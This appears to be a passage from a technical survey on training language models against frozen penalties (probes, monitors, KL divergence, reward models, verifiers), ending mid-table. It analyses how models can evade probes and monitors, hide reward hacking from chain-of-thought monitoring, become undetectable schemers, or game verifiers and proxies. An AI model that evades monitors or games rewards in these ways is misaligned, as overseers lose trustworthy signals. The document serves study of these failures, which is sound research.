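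Another remedy, which a frozen target rules out, is to change the proxy as the sensitivities change. Updating the proxy guarantees improvement if it always includes the most sensitive attributes, the machine wastes no resources and the world changes slowly between updates.

### The case against training on interpretability signals

Probes and other interpretability tools give developers information about how a model produces its answers. Developers also need this information to check whether training worked, so using it as a penalty raises an extra worry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

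Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turns the objection into a rule that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on a tool that analyses the method. Otherwise, training favours forms of the bad behaviour that the tool doesn't detect. Mowshowitz was responding to OpenAI experiments by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in which models penalized for suspicious written reasoning learned to cheat without mentioning it in that reasoning. A developer whose reward model fails can still look for signs of hacking inside the policy, but a probe that fails after serving as the penalty gives reassuring readings while the behaviour remains.

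Using a monitor indirectly can have a similar effect. If developers fix only the training tasks on which a monitor caught a model cheating, the remaining opportunities to cheat are those the monitor missed. Training only on outputs does not fully protect the reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning.

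Satya Benson, in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), is unsure whether the objection applies to Goodfire's proposal. Instead of penalizing whatever a detector flags, the company would split each training update into components with recognizable meanings and choose which to apply. This would avoid the problem if the components captured every way of learning the unwanted behaviour, but training could still use any that remained unlabelled, much as the model in Goodfire's example found another way to express pirate speech.

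### How readily training finds honest behaviour

The main reply to the pessimists is that real training is finite and usually makes the easiest improvement first. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals* argues that if an acceptable behaviour also satisfies the penalty, breaking the penalty only has to be harder than learning that behaviour. The post adds that all training applies pressure to some proxy, so experiments are needed to find out whether internal signals are more fragile than outputs. It also says that developers who train against one frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards, which would weaken the claim that they lose the tool, but it lists this as an open question.

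Mowshowitz accepts part of this reply. He agrees that a model is likely to learn not to cheat before it learns to fool the monitor, and he expects evasion only after much more optimization. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long training can continue before the model starts evading the monitor.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) treats whether a fixed target will be exploited as a question about the ratio of honest attempts to undetected hacks. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at some tasks, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. Most of the other 16 are probably honest, and very few are hacks the probe missed. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviours that already occur, so penalizing the flagged attempts should mostly strengthen honest ones.

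The argument depends on whether hidden hacks earn more reward than honest outputs. Suppose 50% of outputs are visible hacks, 49.5% are honest and 0.5% are hidden hacks, and the penalty eliminates the visible ones. If honest outputs and hidden hacks earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps them in the same proportion and is 99% honest. If a hidden hack earns 1 more than an honest answer, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 multiplies the odds of a hidden hack relative to an honest answer by 148 and hacks about 60% of the time. An accurate probe gives honest behaviour an initial advantage, but a higher reward for hidden hacks can outweigh it.

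Finite sampling also limits exploitation, because reinforcement learning cannot directly reward an output it never samples. A run of 2 million outputs would include a one-in-10,000 hack about 200 times, but would have only a 0.2% chance of including a hack whose rate stayed at one in a billion. However, Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) points out that once an evasive behaviour occurs by chance, a reward will make it more common. Partly evasive behaviour may also earn some reward, so training could reach full evasion in small steps.

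The ratio also depends on how the training signal reaches the model. If developers backpropagate through the probe, training can push the model toward evading it before any evasive output appears. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* predicts that this will fail, because rotating one internal representation is easier than changing the many circuits behind reward hacking. It describes reinforcement learning on the probe's score as safer, and running the probe on a frozen copy of the model as safer still. It acknowledges that the argument probably fails against a superintelligent model that deliberately tries to subvert the probe.

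*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* applies similar reasoning to whole models. A schemer is a model that deceives its developers about its aims. Let a be the probability that training produces an aligned model, w the probability of a schemer that the monitor can detect, and s the probability of a schemer that it cannot. If training against the monitor removes the detectable schemers and changes nothing else, the probability of an undetectable schemer rises from s to s/(a + s). With a at 65%, w at 30% and s at 5%, that is a rise from 5% to 7.1%, although the probability of an aligned model also rises, from 65% to 92.9%.

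Training might also teach honesty more broadly. The post measures this with a coefficient R, the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. The probability of an undetectable schemer does not rise if:

$$R\ge\frac{1-s}{a}=1+\frac{w}{a}$$

In the example, R must be at least 1.46. If detectable schemers were more common, with w at 60% and a at 35%, R would have to be at least 2.71. Frequent detections are therefore a reason for more caution about training on the monitor, even though they provide more training examples. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating R by training against some monitors and testing with others whose errors are unrelated. One commenter doubts that developers have enough such monitors.

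The pessimists are right only if training can reach a hidden form of the bad behaviour, that form earns more reward than honest behaviour after the penalty, and it has time to become common before training stops. Skalse and colleagues prove that bad policies with higher scores can exist, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe what complete optimization does to attributes the target omits, but neither result establishes that a particular run will meet these conditions. The optimists' case depends on an honest alternative that is easier to find and earns nearly as much reward, at least until training stops. That premise is weakest on tasks the model cannot solve honestly, where evading the penalty may be the only way to earn a high reward.

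## The view that it depends on what the frozen part reads

Other researchers think that how long a fixed penalty keeps working during training depends mostly on what the frozen component takes as input and whether training can change what that input means. If the unwanted behaviour cannot occur without changing the measured quantity, a fixed penalty can survive heavy optimization.

Researchers hold this view in different forms. Lu and colleagues look for a bottleneck in the network and put the penalty there. Goodfire focuses on how the training signal reaches the model and whether an acceptable behaviour is still available to the model. Its essay describes this principle as not fighting gradient descent.

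### A test for when an anchor resists

Let g be the quantity that the frozen component measures, and let the penalty Ω(θ) be the distance of g from its starting value. Let B(θ) be the rate of unwanted behaviour. The leakage at tolerance ε is the highest rate of unwanted behaviour among all models whose penalty is at most ε:

$$L(\varepsilon)=\max_{\theta:\;\Omega(\theta)\le\varepsilon} B(\theta)$$

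An anchor resists at tolerance ε if L(ε) is small. If the starting model already misbehaves, Ω instead measures the distance from a chosen target, such as a low probe score.

Because the definition covers every model, it does not depend on how good the optimizer is. Optimization pressure matters only through the size of the penalty that training is willing to accept, and the coefficient λ limits that. The starting model pays no penalty. Any model that beats it on the penalized objective must therefore have gained at least as much reward as it pays:

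$$\lambda\,\Omega(\theta)\le R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad B(\theta)\le L(R/\lambda)$$

Here R is the most that the average reward can rise. In supervised fine-tuning, R is the starting task loss, because that loss cannot fall below zero. If the loss starts at 2 and λ is 50, the penalty cannot exceed 0.04 in any model that improves on the starting one, however long it trains. This limit is loose. For the one-in-10,000 hack at β = 0.2, it allows a divergence of 5 nats, but the optimal policy diverges by only 0.06.

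To be useful, an anchor needs low leakage, and the model that developers want must fall within the tolerance. A penalty that holds every weight in place has no leakage, but it also prevents all learning.

Nobody can check every model, but a single model that misbehaves while keeping the penalty small is enough to show that the penalty can't be relied on to prevent misbehavior. Developers can look for such a model by deliberately training one to do both. Lu and colleagues did this for limits on weight distance and on the average drift of hidden states, and found counterexamples to both.

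### How the common anchors do on the test

For a KL penalty, g is the policy's distribution over answers, and by Pinsker's inequality the leakage rate is at most the starting rate plus √(ε/2). The KL penalty therefore passes the test, but only for small divergences on the training prompts.

For a reward model, g is the average score. A padded answer and a thorough one can earn the same score, so leakage depends on how accurate the reward model is on everything the policy could write, which is a much larger set of texts than the reward model was trained on.

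Weight distance is a less obvious case. Two models at zero distance are identical, and behaviour changes continuously with the weights, so a tight enough limit must work. But such a limit may also rule out useful learning. In Lu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on a harmless classification task moved the weights by more than 2, while restoring harmful behaviour required moving them by less than 1, so no single limit could have allowed the first and prevented the second.

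Lu and colleagues trace this to redundancy, meaning that many different weight changes produce the same behaviour. Their argument restricts the change in one layer's weight matrix to a thin random slice:

$$\Delta W=b\,a^{\top}$$

The vector a is random and fixed, and training can adjust only b. If G is the gradient of the harmful training loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient with respect to b is Ga. This is zero only if a lies in the null space of G, the set of vectors that G maps to zero. If G is not zero, a random vector has zero probability of being in that set. Almost every random slice therefore contains a direction that lowers the harmful loss.

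The slope is gentler in such a slice, typically about 1/64 of the full gradient (one over the square root of 4,096) for steps of equal size in a layer with 4,096 inputs. This slows training but doesn't stop it. A defence that blocks a few harmful directions leaves thousands of others open, and two random directions in a space this large are nearly perpendicular.

The proof guarantees only a first step downhill. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that training will reach a harmful model. Their evidence for that comes from experiments, in which all eight of their random slices led to a harmful model.

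### A linear probe in two dimensions

A probe on the policy's own activations fails the test for a reason that two dimensions are enough to show. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, (h₁, h₂). Before training, harmful answers produce the state (2, 0) and harmless ones produce (−2, 0). A frozen linear probe computes

$$s=w\cdot h+b,\qquad w=(1,0),\quad b=0$$

and flags any answer with a positive score. The score depends only on h₁. Training against the probe could then change the states in several ways:

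| Change | Harmful answers | Harmless answers | Probe scores | Can a new probe separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 | Yes, as the old one does |
| Shift | (−3, 0) | (−7, 0) | −3 and −7 | Yes, with a threshold at −5 |
| Rotation and shift | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | −1 and −1 | Yes, by reading h₂ |
| Removal | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | −2 and −2 | No |

The probe flags nothing after any of these changes, but only removal erases the information from where the probe reads. Even then, the network might carry it in another layer or at another token. A low score therefore does not show that the model has lost the concept, let alone stopped the behaviour.

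The behaviour can survive because training also changes the layers after the probe. Suppose a later layer used to produce harmful text when h₁ was above 0. After the shift it can use a threshold of −5, and after the rotation it can use h₂. Training can change both how the network encodes the concept and how later layers decode it, while the frozen probe still decodes it the old way.

Backpropagating through the probe makes the shift especially easy. The gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state is w for every token, so training pushes all the states in the same direction, −w. Adding one constant vector to every state is enough to stop the probe from detecting the behaviour, while removing the behaviour itself would take different changes for different inputs.

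Fixing a linear probe's score on a hidden state with d dimensions constrains one direction and leaves d − 1 free. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, so one probe leaves 4,095 free and sixteen leave at least 4,080. Most penalties constrain the state even less, because they only require the score to fall below a threshold.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) recorded the shift in a real network. The researchers took a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it to lower the score of a frozen harmfulness probe. Over the first few steps, the states for harmful and harmless answers moved together along −w until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. The two groups remained separable, and a new probe fitted after training ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless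 one 90% of the time, compared with 89% before training.

Continued training can also stop a probe from detecting a concept. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. An affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can undo both the shift and the rotation in the example. Such a map, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases, so the information was still in the network but its coordinates had changed.

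Constraining the free directions too is an obvious remedy, but it can destroy information that the probe does not capture. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* tested an objective that pulled activations towards their own reconstruction from what the probe recovered. At every strength tested, the objective removed content that had been readable, while the model predicted text as well as before. Goodfire's essay lists shifts in the meaning of a model's components during training as perhaps the hardest problem for its own programme.

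### What a frozen copy removes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, distinguish two ways of evading a probe. In representation evasion, the model changes its internal activations so that the probe no longer detects the behaviour. In semantic evasion, it exploits errors that the probe already made before training. To tell them apart, Wong and colleagues run the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with those of the original:

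$$s_{\text{policy}}(y)=s_{\text{copy}}(y)+\big[s_{\text{policy}}(y)-s_{\text{copy}}(y)\big]$$

The first term depends only on the text, and the bracket measures how far the activations have drifted. Suppose a probe scored a hack 0.9 before training. The policy later rewords the hack, and the new version scores 0.2 on the policy's activations and 0.7 on the original model's. The new wording accounts for 0.2 of the fall and the changed activations for 0.5.

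If the reward comes from a probe on a frozen copy, the bracket drops out of the reward altogether. The policy's weights can affect the score only by changing which answers it writes, so the gradient has a single term:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_{\text{copy}}(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_{\text{copy}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

A probe on the policy's own activations would add a second term to the gradient, the average of ∇θ s(y), which measures how the score of an unchanged answer changes with the weights. Backpropagating through the probe includes this term in the update. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the probe's score leaves it out, but the score of a given text can still change as the weights change.

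Prasad and colleagues, summarizing the work on false statements, note that running the probes on a frozen copy stops any gradient from flowing through them. Blocking the gradient would not be enough by itself, because the activations could still drift for other reasons. The frozen copy also keeps that drift from affecting the reward.

Byrnes has proposed a more ambitious separation, in which one part of a system forms beliefs, another learns values, and rewards computed from the beliefs never directly update the part that forms them. A frozen copy is a cruder way to get a similar separation, since the copy doesn't learn at all. In a comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, its author ranks Byrnes's design above a frozen copy but expects it to be hard to build with language models, whose training updates the same network in several stages.

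### The probe becomes a reward model

Like a reward model, a probe on a frozen copy takes a prompt and a finished answer and returns a number. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* points out that a reward model with a linear final layer is basically a probe on the network's last hidden state. Under the leakage test, leakage then depends on whether the policy can write bad text that the probe scores well, and no longer on the geometry of the policy's activations.

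Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes should be harder to exploit than an ordinary reward model. A large reward model can learn many rules that fit a limited set of labels, and some of them fail on new text. A small probe can express far fewer rules, and it starts from concepts the network learned from a vast amount of text. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns how the probe generalizes, and a simple rule can still be wrong. If the frozen copy assigns high confidence to a false claim, a probe that relies on that confidence may reward the policy for making the claim.

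The probes measure only whether a correction or retraction deals with the doubtful claim, so the original model also grades each answer for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward is the product of these grades and the probe score. An answer with a probe score of 0.9 and a legibility grade of 0.1 gets a reward of at most 0.09, which discourages strange text that produces favourable activations in the copy. Good retractions are easier to learn than good corrections, so the researchers added a constraint that pushed the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. The policy became more accurate in their run, but they consider it plausible that further optimization would change the result.

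### Why the output layer is a candidate bottleneck

A frozen copy keeps the policy's internals out of the reward. Lu and colleagues instead put the penalty on the policy's own hidden states, at the one place where the next step of the computation is fixed. The unembedding layer gives each possible next token t a score:

$$\text{score}(t)=h^{\top}w_t$$

Here h is the final hidden state and w_t is a frozen vector for token t. In the two-dimensional example, later layers could adapt to a shift or rotation, but nothing after h can adapt here, so any change in h that affects the scores changes the output.

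This lets us calculate the leakage for a single token. Moving h by a distance δ changes the gap between two tokens' scores by at most δ times the length of the difference between their vectors. Suppose the first word of a refusal leads the first word of a harmful answer by 6 points, or odds of about 400 to 1. If the difference between their vectors has length 1.5 and h moves by at most 1, the lead is still at least 4.5 points, or about 90 to 1. This limit applies however much the weights in earlier layers have changed.

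A penalty on an earlier layer has no such guarantee. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. The final state is therefore the state at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add:

$$h_{\text{final}}=h_\ell+\sum_{j>\ell}u_j$$

Holding h_ℓ in place does not constrain the sum, so later layers can rebuild what the penalty removed. Lu and colleagues found that penalties on layers 2 to 30 of a 32-layer model failed to prevent harmful answers, while a penalty on the last layer succeeded.

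The guarantee applies only to the saved prompts, and it covers only the first token of each answer because the saved state is the one at the end of the prompt. "I cannot help" and "I can help" both begin with "I", and the choice between them depends on a later state that the penalty does not cover. Protection for the rest of the answer, and for other requests, depends on how the network generalizes.

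Lu and colleagues measured distances between final hidden states in the model before fine-tuning to explain why a few prompts might protect many others. The states for a hundred unseen harmful requests were at an average squared distance of about 2.5 from the state for a question about making a bomb, compared with about 6.8 for a hundred harmless prompts. They infer that holding one state in place also holds its neighbours. However, the harmless prompts came from a sentiment-classification task, so they differ from the harmful questions in format as well as subject. Harmless questions with similar wording would be a stricter test of whether the states cluster by harmfulness. Fine-tuning could also pull neighbouring states apart, although the cluster stayed together in the model Lu and colleagues had trained with the penalty.

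### Few harms pass through one known point

Refusal suits this kind of anchor unusually well. A safe model already gives much the same safe reply to most harmful requests, so developers can save the corresponding state without knowing what an attacker will train on. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only preserve the safety of a model that is already safe.

Other failures have no standard safe reply. A program that solves a problem and a program that tampers with its own tests may share most of their tokens, and the difference appears only when someone runs them. Every token passes through the output layer, but holding the final state fixed on coding prompts would also stop the model from learning to code. Developers therefore need to know which values at a point correspond to harm, in addition to knowing that all outputs pass through it.

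Supporters of the structural view can reply that it doesn't require bottlenecks to be common. Developers can use it to identify which penalties deserve trust before a long training run begins, and to see what they give up at each location. A text-only model affects the outside world only through its finished text, so a policy cannot bypass a reward model that grades that text, but the reward model may misjudge it. A single direction in the hidden state may be much easier to interpret, but the policy can route around it. Moving a probe to a frozen copy prevents the policy from routing around it, but the probe may then misjudge what the copy reads.

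Goodfire's version of the view also does not require a complete bottleneck. The leakage test covers every model that satisfies the penalty, whereas Goodfire is concerned with the ones that training would favour. If one of those is harmless, an imperfect anchor may be enough to lead training to it. The essay describes the aim as "giving gradient descent a choice."

A commenter on *Goodfire and training on interpretability* thinks the parts of the model that nobody understands are a fatal gap in this approach. These parts are at least a serious problem for the weaker standard, because predicting which solution training will favour requires some knowledge of the alternatives. Goodfire suggests guiding training with fast methods and checking the finished model with different tools that are slower and more thorough. But Goodfire also concedes in its essay that the most successful interpretability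 tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so a change that hides a behaviour from one of them may hide it from the others.

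## Does a small KL divergence prevent reward hacking?

A small KL divergence stops a policy from misbehaving much more often than its reference model, but it does not ensure that a rising proxy reward reflects better behaviour. For that, extreme errors in the proxy reward must be rare, the reference model must seldom hack, and the divergence must be measured over everything the policy does. Research since 2024 has found cases where each condition fails.

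### Rare outputs with enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards with heavy-tailed errors. An error is heavy-tailed under the reference model if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function. Formally, for every a > 0:

$$e^{at}\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}(e>t)\to\infty\quad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². An error above 1,000,000 then has one chance in a trillion under the reference model. If the policy raises that chance to one in a thousand and otherwise leaves the distribution alone, its average error rises by at least 1,000. The divergence is:

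$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.02\ \text{nats}$$

Rarer and more extreme outputs are an even better bargain:

| Error threshold | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the policy | Rise in average error (at least) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
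| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.0003 |

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of an output's rarity under the frozen model, while the average error rises in proportion to the output's error. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues give outputs with error above t a total probability of c/t, which raises the average error by at least c in the limit. The divergence is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P_ref(e > t)). With heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. If P_ref(e > t) were e^(−t) instead of 1/t², the logarithm would equal t, and the same rise of 1,000 would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats.

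The result also applies to language models because a policy can raise the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on that answer's reward. With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, the penalized objective therefore has no maximum for any penalty weight β.

This does not contradict Pinsker's inequality, because the policy in the example changes its behaviour in only one of every thousand answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average returns to the reference model's level as the divergence goes to zero. The policy then earns an enormous score but does no better than before training, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a single output can do almost unlimited damage, however, the true reward is also heavy-tailed, and the result no longer guarantees that the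 policy does as well as it did before training.

Training may never sample outputs this rare, but a run that samples 2 million outputs would include about two with errors above 1,000, which training could then reinforce. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence will more likely both grow in ordinary training, which leaves room for real improvement.

They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A policy in such a run might be able to adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme its hacks are. More extreme hacks use up more of the allowed divergence, so the policy must either lower the quality of its ordinary answers or hack less often. Once the reward is large, lowering the quality loses less reward than hacking less often.

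### When weakening the penalty is safe

If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero.

For example, suppose both quantities follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference model. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends on their sum, which raises each average by 1/β. Both averages rise by 2 at β = 0.5 and by 5 at β = 0.2, so half of any gain in the proxy is real, however weak the penalty is.

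The theorem's doubtful assumption is that the reward model's error is independent of the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true reward eventually fell under heavy optimization, which the theorem would rule out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error and the true reward were related in those experiments, because text that exploits a reward model often has features people dislike.

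Even unbiased errors can limit how much optimization improves the true reward. In one example, the true reward follows a normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with a true reward between −1 and 1. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But their standard deviation is 2, so almost all the highest proxy scores belong to these mediocre answers. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore never raises the true reward above about 1.

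### Tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify, but random tokens are a poor substitute for a language model's output.

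Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In the heavy-tailed example, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats was enough to raise the average reward by 1,000.

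This is good evidence that heavy tails were not the main problem for these two models. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since both models were small and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also suggest, but don't guarantee, that the errors are light-tailed.

Developers can avoid the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, for example, clip each change in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping would give a large loss and a ruinous one the same reward.

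### Hacks that earn the same reward as correct answers

Many developers now train models with an automatic verifier that gives an answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Such a reward has no extreme values, but a verifier can accept wrong answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the formula for the optimal policy to work out what happens to those mistakes. For two answers y and y′ with the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) cancels:

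$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

The optimal policy therefore gives accepted answers a larger share of the total probability without changing their probabilities relative to each other. Li and colleagues call the probability that an accepted answer is wrong the hack fraction. At the optimum, it equals the reference model's hack fraction for every prompt and every β.

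An unchanged hack fraction can still mean far more hacking. The table shows two tasks with β = 0.2:

| | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Hack fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task, reference model | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Easier task, optimal policy | 79% | 20% | 0.7% | 20% |
| Harder task, reference model | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 91% |
| Harder task, optimal policy | 6% | 57% | 38% | 91% |

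On the harder task, the policy rarely hacked before training because it rarely passed. After training, it hacks more than half the time, at a divergence of about 2.2 nats. The reference model was already ten times as likely to hack as to answer correctly, and the penalty preserved that ratio while training raised the probability of both.

The result also affects how researchers should measure hacking. Suppose a reference model passes one problem 90% of the time, always honestly, and passes another 10% of the time, half of those by hacking. Hacks then make up 5% of all accepted answers. If training brings both pass rates to 100% without changing the share of hacks among accepted answers to each problem, the overall share rises to 25%, and it looks as if training has taught the model to hack. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating the share separately for each prompt and averaging the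 results.

### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues then tested whether real training behaves like this filter. They gave a small transformer 64 single-digit multiplication problems with 100 possible answers each, few enough that they could calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer per problem. They held the number of verifier mistakes constant and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The main runs used no KL penalty and took 400 training steps, with ten random seeds.

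| | Hack fraction | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.128 | 0.441 |
| After, with a different wrong answer for each problem | 0.025 | 0.974 |
| After, with one wrong answer shared by all 64 | 0.160 | 0.840 |

Without the penalty, training removed most of the hacks that worked on only one problem, because all the problems share the same weights. When a wrong answer fails on one problem, the update makes it less likely on the others too, and when it passes, the update makes it more likely on all of them. In a test that gave each problem its own copy of the network, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

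The value of 0.160 is much less certain than the value of 0.025. Individual seeds ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and the median was 0.11, which is below the starting level. The effect was clear at three times the learning rate, where the hack fraction rose in all ten seeds, by an average of 0.60.

A strong KL penalty pulled the policy back towards the filter. When each problem had its own wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 returned the hack fraction to its starting level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty preserved hacks that training would otherwise have removed. A penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty, as in the faster runs with a shared wrong answer.

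Li and colleagues suggest this could explain why earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning amplifies hacking. Weak software tests usually accept different wrong programs on different tasks, whereas editing the test file works on every task. Li and colleagues have not tested this on full-sized language models. Their network has only about 100,000 parameters and learned the hacks from examples they planted.

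Since the penalty cannot remove a hack that earns full reward, developers have to repair the verifier, and some repairs improve accuracy far more than others. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that fixed the same number of mistakes. One removed a single wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each problem. Removing the shared answer left the policy 8 percentage points more accurate at the standard learning rate and 38 points more accurate at the higher one.

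### When the reference model is unsure

Developers would ideally keep a policy close to the behavior of people they trust, but in practice they keep it close to a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people the model imitates.

Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to an action that people never take, because it cannot rule the action out. This mistake adds only about 0.01 nats to the model's training loss, which mainly penalizes giving too little probability to what people do. A policy that always takes the action then has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the people.

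The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that assigns weight to every computer program that could explain people's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. One of those programs behaves like a person until some unprecedented event and then acts to maximise reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this program is only slightly longer than one that behaves like a person throughout. The imitator's training data contain no examples of the event, so they provide no evidence against the switch. A policy that makes the switch therefore adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once, by roughly the program's extra length in bits.

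More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple unprecedented events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the policy was designed so that its divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit over the 256-token conversation.

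With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and received half of the maximum reward. Much of the policy's divergence came from the first few silences. After those, Mixtral also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89%.

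A limit of 20 nats over 256 tokens is only about 0.08 nats per token. In longer conversations with the same total, the 20-nat policy was silent even more often, although its divergence per token was lower. Neither limit is small by the standard of Pinsker's inequality, which no longer restricts how far apart two distributions can be once the divergence reaches 2 nats. The experiment therefore shows how much a policy can change within limits that look small per token, but it doesn't show that a truly small divergence fails to prevent reward hacking.

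Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible account of human behaviour assigns it. If three plausible accounts give an action probabilities of 20%, 10% and 0%, an equal average gives it 10%, but the cautious model gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system asks a person for help the rest of the time. If one of the plausible accounts is correct, the system's KL divergence from this model is at least as large as its divergence from the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

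### Small changes that lead to different situations

A KL penalty usually compares what two policies would do in the same situation. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead the policies into very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator where a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes and the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

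Their remedy is to compare the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)}-1\right]$$

Here μ is the occupancy measure, s is a situation and a is an action. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises far more slowly when a policy favours something the reference policy almost never does. The shift in the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about one million.

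If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The Δ terms are improvements over the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. At a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound requires finite standard deviations, but it doesn't require light tails or an error that is independent of the true reward.

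Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, using the best coefficient for each method:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
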